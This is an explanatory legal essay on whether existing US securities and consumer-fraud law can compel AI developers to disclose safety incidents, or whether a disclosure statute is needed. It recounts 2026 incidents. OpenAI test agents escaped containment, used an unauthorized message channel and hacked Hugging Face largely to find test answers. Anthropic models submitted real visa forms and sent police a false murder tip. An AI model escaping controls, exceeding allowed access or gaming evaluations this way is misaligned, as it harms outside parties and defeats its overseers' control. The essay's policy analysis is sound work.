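# Can Regulators Make AI Developers Disclose Safety Information Under Existing Fraud Law, or Is a Separate Statute Needed?

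## What AI developers must report today, and what the dispute is about

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, test their models before release, often for months. These tests give them information that outsiders cannot easily get about what a model can do (such as break into a computer network or help with dangerous biological work), how well its safeguards work, and whether it has ever escaped the controls meant to confine it. In the United States, developers mostly decide for themselves how much of this safety information to publish.

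The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the sale of shares and other investments, enforces rules against securities fraud. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Antifraud provisions like these forbid misleading others but don't list what a company has to reveal. A disclosure statute specifies information that a company must report whether or not anyone has been misled. The dispute is over whether regulators can use existing laws to get AI safety information from developers, or whether Congress has to write a disclosure statute for AI.

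### Audiences and sources of a duty

People on both sides of this argument use the word "disclosure" for reports to three different audiences. A regulator may keep a report confidential permanently. Investors want information that bears on the value of their shares, which may have little to do with danger, while the public wants to know about the danger. A developer could send a federal agency a full account of an escaped AI agent (a model that acts on its own over many steps) without telling its shareholders or customers.

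Congress or a state legislature can create a legal duty to hand over information by passing a statute. An agency can create one by writing a rule, which binds a whole class of companies, or by issuing an order in an investigation, which binds only the company that receives it. Such an order generally produces documents and testimony for the investigators' own use.

Agency rules and orders both need a basis in statute, because a federal agency has only the powers that Congress gives it. The SEC can demand regular reports from listed companies because Congress gave it that job in 1934, but that authority doesn't let it collect safety reports from a privately held AI company merely because the company's models are dangerous. The FTC's power also comes from an act of Congress, and the commission has to justify its actions under the words "unfair" and "deceptive". An agency that exceeds its statutory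 powers can expect to lose in court, however good its reasons. Someone can therefore believe that the government ought to know something and also that no existing agency may require a company to disclose it.

### The incidents of 2026

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing whose agent it was. Five days later OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, said its own models were responsible.

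The fullest company account is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 26, 2026). OpenAI had lowered several models' safeguards to test how well they could hack. The agents were not supposed to have internet access, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems from July 10 to July 13, mostly to look for answers to the test questions. They obtained some credentials and a limited amount of private data. An OpenAI security alert flagged odd activity on July 19, staff connected it to Hugging Face on July 20, and the company disclosed the incident publicly on July 21.

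Press reports differ on whether the hacking involved two agents or two models. Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* describes two agents carrying out more than 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13, while Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, describes two models. Keith's version is closer to OpenAI's account, in which an unreleased research model did most of the damage and the company's GPT-5.6 Sol did some. "Two" makes sense as a count of models because each model ran as many agents at once, and the agents exchanged messages and divided the work.

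The weeks before the intrusion matter at least as much to the legal question as the intrusion itself. In late May an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorized message channel, along with cases of forbidden internet access. On July 5, after an outage, the company opened a security incident, fixed some of the security gaps and resumed testing. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July problem did not understand what the agents had been doing. It dates the first break-in on an outside platform, a cloud service called Modal, to July 9. Agents had by then been getting past their controls for about six weeks. OpenAI has reported no damage to outsiders from that period, and nobody outside the company had heard about the problem.

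The July 21 announcement also left much unsettled. Within days other AI executives were pressing OpenAI for details, as Fortune (2026) reported, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company was still investigating. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, compared Hugging Face's long report with OpenAI's short one. OpenAI's technical report followed four weeks later, on the same day as an independent study by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups. This is a mixed record for voluntary disclosure. OpenAI named itself within two days of noticing the problem and eventually published much that was unflattering, but it chose the timing, and the first public warning had come from Hugging Face, the company it had harmed.

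*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), by Claude's developer Anthropic, refers to three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic made those cases public on July 30. On October 9 it published milder and stranger cases. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes, among other things, models submitting sensitive forms on real websites. The company called the real-world impact "minimal" and withheld the names of the organizations involved, partly at their request. Some of the names became public anyway. A State Department spokesman said that a model under test had submitted visa applications, according to Gold (2026) in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. The Philadelphia police also issued a statement.

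The visa forms came from a model that was supposed to fill out a practice copy. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026). It did so 20 times, once in May and 19 times in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). The department processed none of the applications.

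On July 18, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a tip about an unsolved murder, with an invented sighting of someone near the scene. The model had been making up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. Anthropic had forbidden it to log in, create accounts or buy anything, but the instructions "did not rule out form submissions", the company said, as quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. A spam filter caught the tip before any investigator saw it.

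The dates below come from the companies where they have given them, and otherwise from the police and the White House.

| Incident (2026) | When it happened | When the developer noticed | When the developer told those affected | When the developer told the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion (OpenAI) | July 10–13 | July 19 | By July 21 | July 21 |
| Visa applications (Anthropic) | May and August | Late September | By October 9 | October 9 |
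| False police tip (Anthropic) | July 18 | September 28 | October 7 | October 9 |

In a statement reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026), the Philadelphia police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the tip unacceptable. The police waited 81 days to hear, and Anthropic itself did not know for the first 72. A duty to report that began at discovery could therefore have shortened the delay by nine days at most. Shortening the rest would require making developers monitor their models more closely, which is a different obligation from reporting what they find.

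### What the law requires now

No general federal law required any of these reports, because none exists. In *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, published by Reuters on September 16, Merken and Scarcella (2026) found no single federal law aimed at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, and no broad duty to disclose dangerous model behavior, alarming new capabilities or deceptive conduct that has not yet caused concrete harm.

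They did find a set of duties that apply to companies in general, each with its own trigger. A public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning roughly that a reasonable investor would care about it. All 50 states require notice when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information, and federal statutes add similar duties in industries such as healthcare and finance. A few states, including California, have begun to write laws specifically for AI developers.

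Other existing laws punish misconduct but do not require reports. The FTC can pursue a company that misrepresents the safety of its systems, for example by hiding known weaknesses or making claims about its safeguards that prove wrong. If an AI system commits what would be a crime, the Justice Department could argue that the company behind it knowingly or recklessly let it happen. These powers may well make companies more careful about what they say, but they come into play after something has gone wrong, and they also give companies some reason to say less.

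Merken and Scarcella concluded that a company that finds alarming behavior in testing may have no clear obligation to tell the public if there is no data breach, investor impact, consumer harm or industry-specific trigger. The false murder tip seems to be such a case, though Anthropic reported it. The tip exposed nobody's data and is unlikely to have influenced an investor, and no detective ever read it.

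The White House has since told developers to disclose incidents immediately and notify the affected parties, Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. This instruction is not a statute, and its legal force is a separate question.

### The two positions

The Trump administration thinks existing law is enough. In September 2026 President Trump wrote that he would "only encourage AI", and that the Justice Department and other law enforcement bodies "will rein things in if we have to". The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that AI companies should answer for the harms their products cause. He has also objected to treating an AI system like a person. If someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, he said, nobody asks what to do about the tool. The Indian Express reported both men's remarks and that the FTC was investigating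 OpenAI, Anthropic and others and planned to send them formal demands for information.

Jay Clayton has made the most explicit case that existing law is enough. He is a former SEC chairman who now serves as director of national intelligence and leads the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force. In an interview reported by Asianet Newsable, he argued that consumer-protection and product-liability laws, together with the Justice Department and other agencies, can already deal with harms from AI. He compared the technology to aviation, where the government promoted flying and safety at the same time. The comparison fits his argument poorly, because aircraft operators have to report accidents to the government under rules written for that purpose. The question is not quite settled within the administration, since the task force had 120 days from early October to review existing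 laws and recommend a response.

The sponsors of several federal bills and a number of developers take the other side. One sponsor called a proposal a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill"; it would make companies report such things as attempts to evade human oversight. Anthropic has openly campaigned for regulation. In its registration statement, the document a company files with the SEC before selling shares to the public, it warned of a business risk that its statements on AI regulation could bring heightened government scrutiny, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic warns Trump administration could target company employees' visas*.

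The two sides are partly answering different questions. Clayton and Ferguson are discussing who is liable once an AI system has hurt somebody, and on that they may be largely right, since a company whose agents wreck another firm's servers is exposed to many existing laws. The bill's sponsor is discussing the weeks before that, when only the developer knows of the danger and nobody has been hurt. Existing law could deal adequately with the harm and still do little to make developers warn anyone beforehand.

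The administration could reply that the threat of liability gives a company a reason to fix problems early, whether or not it tells anyone, and that general laws against deception do not go out of date each time the technology changes. The FTC's demands may also reveal a good deal, at least to the government. The strength of this reply depends on how far each law applies when a company has said nothing.

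### Four test cases

What an AI developer must report depends mostly on what the company has said, whom the event has hurt and who can buy the company's shares. Each of the hypothetical cases below changes one of those facts.

1. *Silent near miss.* During a test, a developer's agents leave the environment that should hold them. They harm nobody. The company has never made any statement about how it contains its models, and it makes none now.
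2. *Contradicted assurance.* The same thing happens, but the company had already told its customers that its models are securely contained.
3. *Outside harm.* The agents get out and damage another firm's systems.
4. *Listed company.* The escape happens at a company whose shares trade publicly, so that people are buying and selling those shares without knowing about it.

The first case is a near miss only in the loose sense that nobody got hurt. In October, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents of this kind. Under that guidance, as Hoefer reports, an event is a "control incident" when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside is affected. A "near-miss" is an event that only created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. By these definitions, the first case is a control incident.

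OpenAI's six weeks from late May to early July come close to the first case, but they belong under the second if the company had told customers anything definite about how it confined its models. Real cases will probably tend to fall under the second, because a big company has usually said something reassuring about security somewhere, so pure examples of the first may be rarer than the debate implies. Hugging Face is a clear example of the third case, as are the three intrusions that Anthropic reported in July. The fourth case already applies to Google, whose parent company, Alphabet, is publicly traded. It may soon apply to Anthropic, which confirmed in October that it plans to list its shares.

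## False statements, half-truths and silence in securities fraud law

American courts have spent decades working out when a company's silence counts as fraud, in many cases under the SEC's Rule 10b-5. The SEC wrote the rule to implement Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which bans deception in the buying and selling of securities (shares, bonds and similar investments). Paragraph (b) of the rule forbids untrue statements of material fact, and it also forbids leaving out a material fact if the speaker's other statements would mislead without it. Paragraphs (a) and (c) forbid fraudulent schemes and practices more generally.

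### What a plaintiff has to prove

Shalina Kumar, a federal judge in Michigan, listed the elements of a claim in a March 2025 ruling on General Motors (GM) and its robotaxi subsidiary Cruise (FindLaw, *In re: General Motors Company Securities Litigation*). Under paragraph (b), a plaintiff needs all of the following.

1. *Statement.* The defendant said or wrote something. Press statements and blog posts can count, as well as official filings.
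2. *Falsity.* A reasonable investor, reading the statement in context, would have taken it to mean something untrue, or would have drawn a wrong conclusion because of what the speaker left out.
3. *Materiality.* There is a substantial likelihood that the true facts would have significantly changed the "total mix" of information for a reasonable investor.
4. *Scienter.* The speaker intended to deceive or, in most courts, was reckless. Recklessness is a good deal worse than carelessness: the danger must have been so obvious that any reasonable person would have known of it.
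5. *Connection with a trade.* The deception was connected with somebody's purchase or sale of a security.

Section 10(b) applies to any security, including shares in companies that aren't listed on a stock exchange. OpenAI and Anthropic have both raised money by selling shares privately, so the section already covers what they tell the buyers.

Investors can sue under Rule 10b-5 themselves, a right that courts inferred and Congress never expressly granted. They also have to prove that they relied on the deception and that it caused them to lose money. For a widely traded share, courts will presume reliance, on the theory that the market price reflects public statements. People who bought shares privately do not get this presumption. A 1995 statute also requires private plaintiffs to set out specific facts at the start, generally before they can see any of the company's files, and those facts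 must make fraud at least as convincing an explanation as an innocent one. An investor who merely suspects that a developer is hiding a bad test result will find this very hard, since the evidence is inside the company.

The SEC doesn't have to prove reliance or loss, and it can demand documents before it sues. It can also sue under other provisions, such as Section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act of 1933, which covers false statements and half-truths in the sale of securities and requires only negligence.

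### Macquarie and the right to say nothing

The leading decision on silence is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024). Macquarie owned a business that stored oil and other liquids, including No. 6 fuel oil, which is about 3% sulfur. In 2016 the International Maritime Organization, a United Nations agency, adopted a 0.5% sulfur cap on ships' fuel, to take effect by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for No. 6 fuel oil was shrinking, and its share price fell about 41%.

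Moab Partners, an investor, sued, arguing that Macquarie had a duty to disclose the threat to its fuel-oil business and that breaking this duty was fraud. It based the duty on Item 303, an SEC regulation that requires listed companies to describe in their periodic reports any known trends likely to have a material effect on their results. The trial court dismissed the suit, but the appeals court in New York revived it, holding that a violation of Item 303 could by itself support a Rule 10b-5 claim. The Supreme Court took the case to settle a disagreement among appeals courts on this point.

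The Court ruled unanimously for Macquarie. Justice Sonia Sotomayor started from the text of paragraph (b), which requires a speaker to add whatever facts are necessary to make "statements made" not misleading. A court therefore has to find a statement before it can ask whether anything was missing from it. A half-truth meets this requirement, but a pure omission does not. Sotomayor compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them he had dessert.

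Sotomayor then pointed to section 11(a) of the Securities Act, which creates liability when a registration statement leaves out a fact "required to be stated therein". Congress therefore knew how to impose liability for plain silence, but neither section 10(b) nor Rule 10b-5(b) has similar words. Moab and the federal government had argued that investors expect a company's report to contain everything Item 303 requires, so any omission misleads them. Sotomayor replied that this would turn every missing item into a half-truth and change the rule's subject from fraud to disclosure. She added that the SEC can still enforce Item 303 directly.

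This reasoning applies even when a company has a duty to disclose. Macquarie had one, if Moab's allegations were true, and its silence still wasn't fraud under Rule 10b-5(b). A developer that failed to file an incident report required by a state AI law would break that law, but presumably would not violate Rule 10b-5(b) unless it also made a misleading statement.

In a footnote, the Court left open what counts as a "statement made", when a half-truth becomes misleading, and whether a pure omission can violate paragraphs (a) and (c).

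Donald Langevoort, a securities law professor at Georgetown, argues in *The Moving Pieces of Corporate Disclosure* (2025) that Macquarie was never really silent. He starts from the Court's own example of a half-truth, in which a seller tells a buyer about two planned roads near a property but not about a third that might cut through it. He compares this to a company whose report describes two threats to its business and omits a third. The investor, like the land buyer, wrongly assumes the list is complete, and is no more foolish for doing so. On this view, the misleading statement is the whole section of the report. Langevoort concedes that a company that openly refused to answer Item 303, or filed nothing, would deceive nobody.

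He expects defense lawyers to read *Macquarie* as limiting half-truths to cases where the omitted and stated facts concern the same subject. He also thinks the Court put too much weight on the SEC's remaining powers. Two of the three tiers of civil penalties require proof of fraud, and investors can no longer bring class actions over pure silence, though such suits are the biggest financial threat to a company that conceals something.

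Langevoort's argument depends on readers expecting a document to be complete. They don't expect this of most of what AI developers publish, but they might expect it of a system card, the report that a developer issues with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards. If a card gives the results of nine tests for dangerous capabilities and leaves out a tenth that went badly, this is like leaving out the third road. Because all ten tests concern the same subject, the omission would probably be a half-truth even on the narrow reading that Langevoort fears.

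Warnings can also mislead. Facebook's annual report for 2016 said that improper access to user data could happen. Investors alleged that Facebook already knew the firm Cambridge Analytica had misused such data, and a divided appeals court let their claim go ahead. The Supreme Court agreed to review the decision but then dismissed the case without ruling. A developer that warns investors that its agents "could" escape from testing, after some already have, could face a similar claim.

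### Materiality and unlikely catastrophes

A danger that a developer knows about can be material even if it will probably never come about, provided its effect on the company would be large enough. In *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), in which a company had falsely denied being in merger talks, the Supreme Court held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on balancing its probability against its magnitude for the company.

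Suppose a developer is worth $400 billion, and a catastrophe caused by one of its models would wipe out the company and do $2 trillion of damage to everyone else. Investors assume the chance of this is 1 in 1,000 a year. Internal tests then show it is 1 in 100. The shareholders' expected annual loss rises from $0.4 billion to $4 billion, an increase of $3.6 billion. This is 0.9% of the company's value, or $90 on a holding of $10,000. If the tests had only doubled the estimate, to 2 in 1,000, the increase would be $10 on the same holding.

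No court has set a percentage at which a fact becomes material, and a tenfold rise in the chance of losing everything might well matter to a reasonable investor whatever the arithmetic. But the example shows that materiality to investors is a poor measure of danger to the public. The expected damage to outsiders rises by $18 billion, five times the increase for shareholders, and hardly any of that counts in the calculation because shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. A one-in-five chance of a delayed product launch that would cost the company $20 billion also comes to $4 billion, so by this test the possible delay matters as much to investors as the possible catastrophe.

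This partly helps those who want to use existing law. A near miss can be material for commercial reasons, because customers may leave or a release may be delayed. But the law then protects investors against those commercial consequences, so a developer with an alarming test result but no prospect of losing business over it could reasonably conclude that the result was immaterial.

### Vague promises and opinions

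Courts dismiss many complaints because the statement was puffery, meaning it was too vague for anyone to rely on. Pao, Waxman and Piroli (2026), in *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation*, describe a suit against GitLab, a software company that investors accused of overstating what its AI tools could do. A federal court in California dismissed the suit in August 2025, partly because GitLab repeatedly wrote "we believe", "we think" and "we feel". The investors had also found three former employees who complained of poor performance, but none named a particular feature that fell short.

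In December 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit over Tesla's self-driving technology. According to Pao and colleagues, the judges noted that Elon Musk had said humans drive more safely with the technology's help, not that it was safer than a human driver. The court also held that Tesla's warnings about "highly complex" technology weakened any inference of fraud from its failure to meet its own deadlines. AI developers publish many similar warnings and could make the same argument.

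Statements of opinion can still create liability, however. In *Omnicare* (2015), a pharmacy company had told investors that it believed its contracts complied with the law, and the government later sued over them. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't untrue merely because it turns out to be wrong, but it can mislead if the speaker omits facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect to know. The Court gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. As Langevoort recounts, the investors argued that Omnicare had kept quiet about doubts among its own lawyers, and the Court sent the case back for further review, warning that pleading such a claim is "no small task." *Omnicare* was decided under section 11, but lower courts have also applied it to Rule 10b-5.

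These rulings suggest how a court might treat phrases that developers commonly use. "We take safety seriously" is almost certainly puffery, because no test result could prove it false. "Tested before release" is a statement of fact. It is literally true if the developer ran any tests, but it could be a half-truth if the tests covered an earlier version of the model, or if the developer released the model after it failed them. "We believe our safeguards are adequate" is an opinion, and under *Omnicare* it might mislead if the developer's own testers had just reported the opposite. "Our agents run without internet access" leaves the least room for argument, because a single log file could disprove it.

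Even a specific phrase can be misleading or not depending on its context. Mondaq's *Central District of California Denies Motion for Judgment on the Pleadings* mentions a 2025 appeals decision on the slogan "tongue and done", which a drug company had used for an opioid. The investors lost because they had not shown that the slogan would have misled a reasonable investor, who normally looks at the surrounding information.

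### The Cruise case

The GM suit is the closest thing so far to a securities case about hidden AI safety information. On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and then drove on, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and other senior staff knew this within hours, according to the complaint. Cruise gave the media a video that ended before the dragging and claimed in talking points that the car had stopped on impact. Cruise publicly admitted the dragging on October 24, the day California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its permit.

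GM investors sued over those statements and over earlier claims about the technology. In March 2025 Judge Kumar let part of the suit proceed.

| Statement | Outcome in March 2025 |
|---|---|
| The cars were "fully driverless" | Mostly dismissed: investors would have understood that no safety driver was in the car, and that was true |
| The cars had "Level 4" autonomy | Survived against Cruise, Vogt and chief operating officer Wayne West; dismissed against GM and its executives for lack of scienter |
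| The cars were safer than human drivers | Dismissed: the complaint had no facts about human drivers to compare |
| Cruise could already run a commercial robotaxi business | Survived, because the defendants challenged it too late |
| The car stopped after the October crash | Survived against Cruise and Vogt |

"Level 4" is a grade in a standard published by SAE, an engineers' society. A Level 4 car must handle all the driving within its intended conditions and bring itself to a safe stop when something goes wrong. The complaint alleged that remote workers took over part of the driving 2–4% of the time and that cars often stalled in traffic. Kumar could compare these allegations with the standard, and she found that they plausibly contradicted Cruise's claim. Pao and colleagues conclude that technical terms are riskier for companies than plain English, and treat the "fully driverless" claims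 as puffery. The ruling doesn't go that far. Kumar dismissed most of those claims because of what the words meant in context, and she found another plain phrase, "the human out of the loop", specific enough to be false. The challenge to that phrase failed only because the executive who used it did not appear to know it was false. If a developer announced that a model had met a defined level in the developer's own safety framework, a court could similarly compare the announcement with the framework.

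Government records helped both sides. Complaints to the motor vehicles department supported the allegation that the cars malfunctioned, and Cruise's recall of its entire fleet in November 2023 helped connect the investors' losses to the truth about the technology. But California's regulators had assumed in their rules that driverless cars would have remote operators, which supported Cruise's reading of "fully driverless".

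The most damaging evidence of intent came from a law firm's report that Cruise had commissioned and released. According to that report, Vogt had insisted on approving every video and media statement. Cruise had also shown the full crash video to some regulators and withheld it from others. Kumar saw no legitimate reason for this selective disclosure, and it weakened Cruise's innocent explanation that it had been concentrating on its investigation. For the "Level 4" claims, she relied on internal safety assessments and monthly reports that Vogt and West had received. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, had attended board meetings and followed Cruise's progress, but the complaint did not show that she knew the particular facts that made those claims false.

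Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026), in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, expect the same of state AI laws. Once a developer has to file incident reports and risk assessments with a state, investors can compare those filings with its public statements. If they are right, a disclosure statute would make fraud law more effective by creating the records needed to prove fraud.

In February 2026 Kumar dismissed the remaining claims against GM and its executives, according to *GM Wins Motion for Reconsideration, Securing Full Dismissal of Securities Class Action* (2026), by GM's law firm, Paul, Weiss. Cruise's people, not GM's, had made the surviving statements about commercial readiness.

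The suit was a late way to get safety information to the public. The state regulator acted 22 days after the crash. The investors sued in December 2023, after the main facts were out, and waited until March 2025 for a ruling on whether their case could go ahead.

### The SEC's AI cases

Private suits over AI statements have become more common. Pao, Brien and Quinn cite a count of 16 new securities class actions in 2025, up from 15 in 2024 and 7 in 2023. Plaintiffs mostly complain that a company exaggerated what its AI could do or how much money it would make.

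The SEC's own cases have less to do with safety. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* describes two early ones, against the investment firms Delphia and Global Predictions, which advertised AI abilities they did not have. Legal 500's *Three New SEC Cases Show Continued Scrutiny Of AI-washing Claims* (2026) found no SEC action focused on AI claims in the first half of 2026, then three in August and September. The first-half count seems to omit a complaint the SEC filed in Texas in May against a promoter named Fuller, whose AI trading bots allegedly did not work as he had described.

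The first of the three later cases involved an actual AI company. According to the SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026), the start-up raised more than $5.3 million from over 4,000 people through crowdfunding and other small offerings. It projected revenue of up to $250 million by 2024 and claimed a customer waiting list that did not exist. The SEC charged negligence under section 17(a)(2). The company and its founder settled without admitting the allegations, and the founder agreed to pay a $50,000 penalty and give back $50,000 plus interest. The case confirms that the SEC can pursue companies that aren't listed on a stock exchange.

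On September 29, 2026, the SEC announced the other two cases, against Cryptoaiml and TSAI Pro, along with related entities. It alleges that the first group took more than $12.5 million through a fake trading platform with AI-generated tips, and that the second took $2.8 million by renting out trading bots that did not exist.

Neither the three cases nor the earlier ones concerned withheld safety information. GenesisAI came nearest to an omission case, since the SEC alleged that it "failed to disclose" that its forecasts had no reasonable basis, but the hidden facts were about revenue and customers. The SEC may still be able to bring a case over withheld safety information, but anyone who relies on securities fraud law to get test results or incidents disclosed is relying on a use of it that the SEC has yet to try.

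### The silent near miss and the contradicted assurance

In the near-miss example where the company stays silent, a Rule 10b-5(b) claim fails at the first element under *Macquarie*, however grave and material the danger, because the company has never said anything about containment that the omission could make misleading. Section 17(a)(2) doesn't help the SEC either, since it also requires a statement.

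There are a few narrow ways around this. Executives who know something material and secret must not sell their own shares to people who don't know it, but they can comply by not selling. Paragraphs (a) and (c) might cover a company that falsified its test logs, for example, though Kumar, following earlier decisions, required something more than misstatements and omissions for a claim of that kind. Investors can also question a company directly. Langevoort discusses *Laidlaw v. Organ* (1817), in which a tobacco buyer knew that the War of 1812 had ended and kept quiet when the seller asked if there was any news. The Supreme Court held that the buyer had no general duty to volunteer the news, but it sent the case back for a jury to consider how he had responded to the question. An investor who is about to put a billion dollars into a developer can ask about escaped agents and insist on a written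 answer, and a false answer would be fraud, but members of the public don't have the leverage to demand one.

In the contradicted assurance, the company did tell customers that its models were securely contained. If it repeats the assurance after the escape, the statement is probably false or a half-truth. If it gave the assurance only before the escape, and it was true then, the case is weaker, because courts disagree about whether a company has to update a statement that later events have made untrue. "Securely contained" might also mean less than it seems to, as "fully driverless" did.

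The other elements could be harder to prove. The company was addressing customers, and whoever sued would have to connect its words with a sale of shares. For a listed company this may be easy, since Kumar accepted press statements that analysts would have considered in valuing GM. A private company's investors would have to show that the assurance reached them. Materiality is doubtful when nobody was hurt, unless secure containment is a large part of what the company sells.

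Scienter depends on who knew about a problem. Executives who didn't understand what their agents had been doing, like the OpenAI leaders who handled the July problem, would look more like Barra than Vogt if they kept reassuring investors. A company whose engineers don't pass bad news upward is better protected against a claim of intentional fraud than one whose executives read every incident report.

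A successful suit would end in damages or a penalty, and the facts might come out during the case. But the rule requires only that the company's statements not mislead. After an escape, the developer could comply either by publishing a full account of what happened or by dropping the words "securely contained" from its later statements.

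## What companies that sell shares to the public must tell investors

Securities law requires a company that sells shares to the public to publish specified information at set times, whether or not it has misled anyone. Under the Securities Act of 1933, the company must file a registration statement with the SEC, usually on Form S-1, before it sells the shares. Under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, it must then file an annual report (Form 10-K), quarterly reports (Form 10-Q), and a Form 8-K soon after certain events, such as a bankruptcy or a change of auditor. The SEC's Regulation S-K lists most of what these documents must contain.

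### Which AI developers have to file

A company must file public reports once it lists its shares on an exchange or sells them in a registered public offering. Section 12(g) of the 1934 Act also requires a company with more than $10 million in assets to register and start reporting once 2,000 people hold a class of its shares, or 500 people who aren't accredited investors (roughly, wealthy or professional ones). The limit used to be 500 holders of any kind, and Google went public in 2004 partly because it had passed that number. Congress raised the limit in 2012 and stopped counting employees who received their shares as pay. An investment fund normally counts as one holder, however many people have put money into it. A private developer can therefore raise tens of billions of dollars from funds and give shares to thousands of employees without ever filing these reports.

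Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta have filed reports for years. SpaceX, the rocket company that owns the AI developer xAI, joined them when it went public in June 2026. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

OpenAI has not yet sold shares to the public. It announced in June that it had confidentially filed for an offering, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has since ruled out a listing in 2026, calling the idea "ill-advised" amid worries about AI safety, according to KJZZ's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026). AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains that companies can keep draft registration statements private until 15 days before they begin presenting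 the offering to investors. Anything OpenAI may have told the SEC about the Hugging Face intrusion in its draft is therefore still secret.

### The items that could bring out safety information

No item in Regulation S-K requires a company to report on the safety of its AI models, but several general items could lead it to disclose some of that information.

| Item | What the company must report | What it might bring out |
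|---|---|---|
| Business (Item 101) | Its products and operations, and the material effects of regulation | How it tests and releases models, in general terms |
| Legal proceedings (Item 103) | Material pending lawsuits, and those it knows a government agency is planning | A suit by a firm that its agents had hacked |
| Risk factors (Item 105) | The material factors that make its shares a risky investment | Dangerous capabilities, weak safeguards, past incidents |
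| Cybersecurity (Item 106, annual report only) | How it manages cyber risks, and whether any have materially affected it | The theft of a model |
| Management's discussion (Item 303) | Known trends and uncertainties reasonably likely to have a material effect on its results | A bad test result that will delay a release |

Most of these items require less disclosure than they seem to. Item 103, for example, covers legal "proceedings", and judges have generally not treated an investigation as one. A developer that received a demand for documents from the FTC therefore probably wouldn't have to report it under that item unless the agency was planning to sue.

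Item 303 covers only what is "reasonably likely". The *Basic* test weighs an event's probability against its magnitude, but the SEC has said since 1989 that this test doesn't apply to Item 303. A 1-in-100 chance that a model destroys the company might therefore be material under *Basic* without being reasonably likely. Such a danger would fall mainly under Item 105, which covers risk factors and lets companies choose how much detail to give.

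Risk factors describe what makes an investment risky, and they also protect the company against lawsuits, as Ervine (2026) notes in *AI: Should Risk Factors Warn of Terminator's 'Judgment Day'?*, a post on a securities law blog. Investors can hardly claim they weren't warned of a danger that the prospectus described, so companies have good reason to mention every danger and little reason to say which ones worry them most.

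### Whether an escaped model is a "cybersecurity incident"

Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, which the SEC adopted in 2023, is the only item designed to make companies report a security failure within days. A company must decide whether a cybersecurity incident is material "without unreasonable delay" after discovering it. If it is, the company has four business days to describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the company. The attorney general can postpone the filing if disclosure would seriously endanger national security or public safety.

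The SEC defines a cybersecurity incident as an "unauthorized occurrence" on, or "conducted through", the company's information systems that jeopardizes the confidentiality, integrity or availability of those systems or of the information on them. If OpenAI had been a listed company when its agents broke into Hugging Face, it might not have had to report the break-in under this definition. The agents worked through OpenAI's systems and had no permission to leave their test environment. The lack of a human attacker shouldn't matter, because the SEC said when it adopted the rule that an accident can be an unauthorized occurrence. But the systems the agents jeopardized belonged to Hugging Face, so on the most natural reading the definition doesn't cover what they did there. The SEC wrote it with the victims of attacks in mind, and a listed Hugging Face would have had to report the break-in if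 it was material.

The SEC could argue that the agents had first defeated OpenAI's own controls and so compromised the integrity of its systems. This argument seems plausible where an agent changes its permissions or gets through a network barrier. It is weaker where someone left the barrier open, as happened in the tests that led to Anthropic's intrusions. Information systems also include resources that a company uses but doesn't own, so damage to a rented cloud service might count if the developer's data or operations were at risk.

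Even under a generous reading of the item, the public would not have learned of the Hugging Face intrusion sooner. OpenAI's staff made the connection on Monday, July 20. If the company had judged the incident material that day, its filing would have been due on Friday, July 24, three days after its actual public announcement. The item might have helped more with the escapes of the preceding six weeks. But the four-day deadline would not have started running until OpenAI judged an escape material, and the leaders responsible did not yet understand what was happening.

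### What Anthropic told investors

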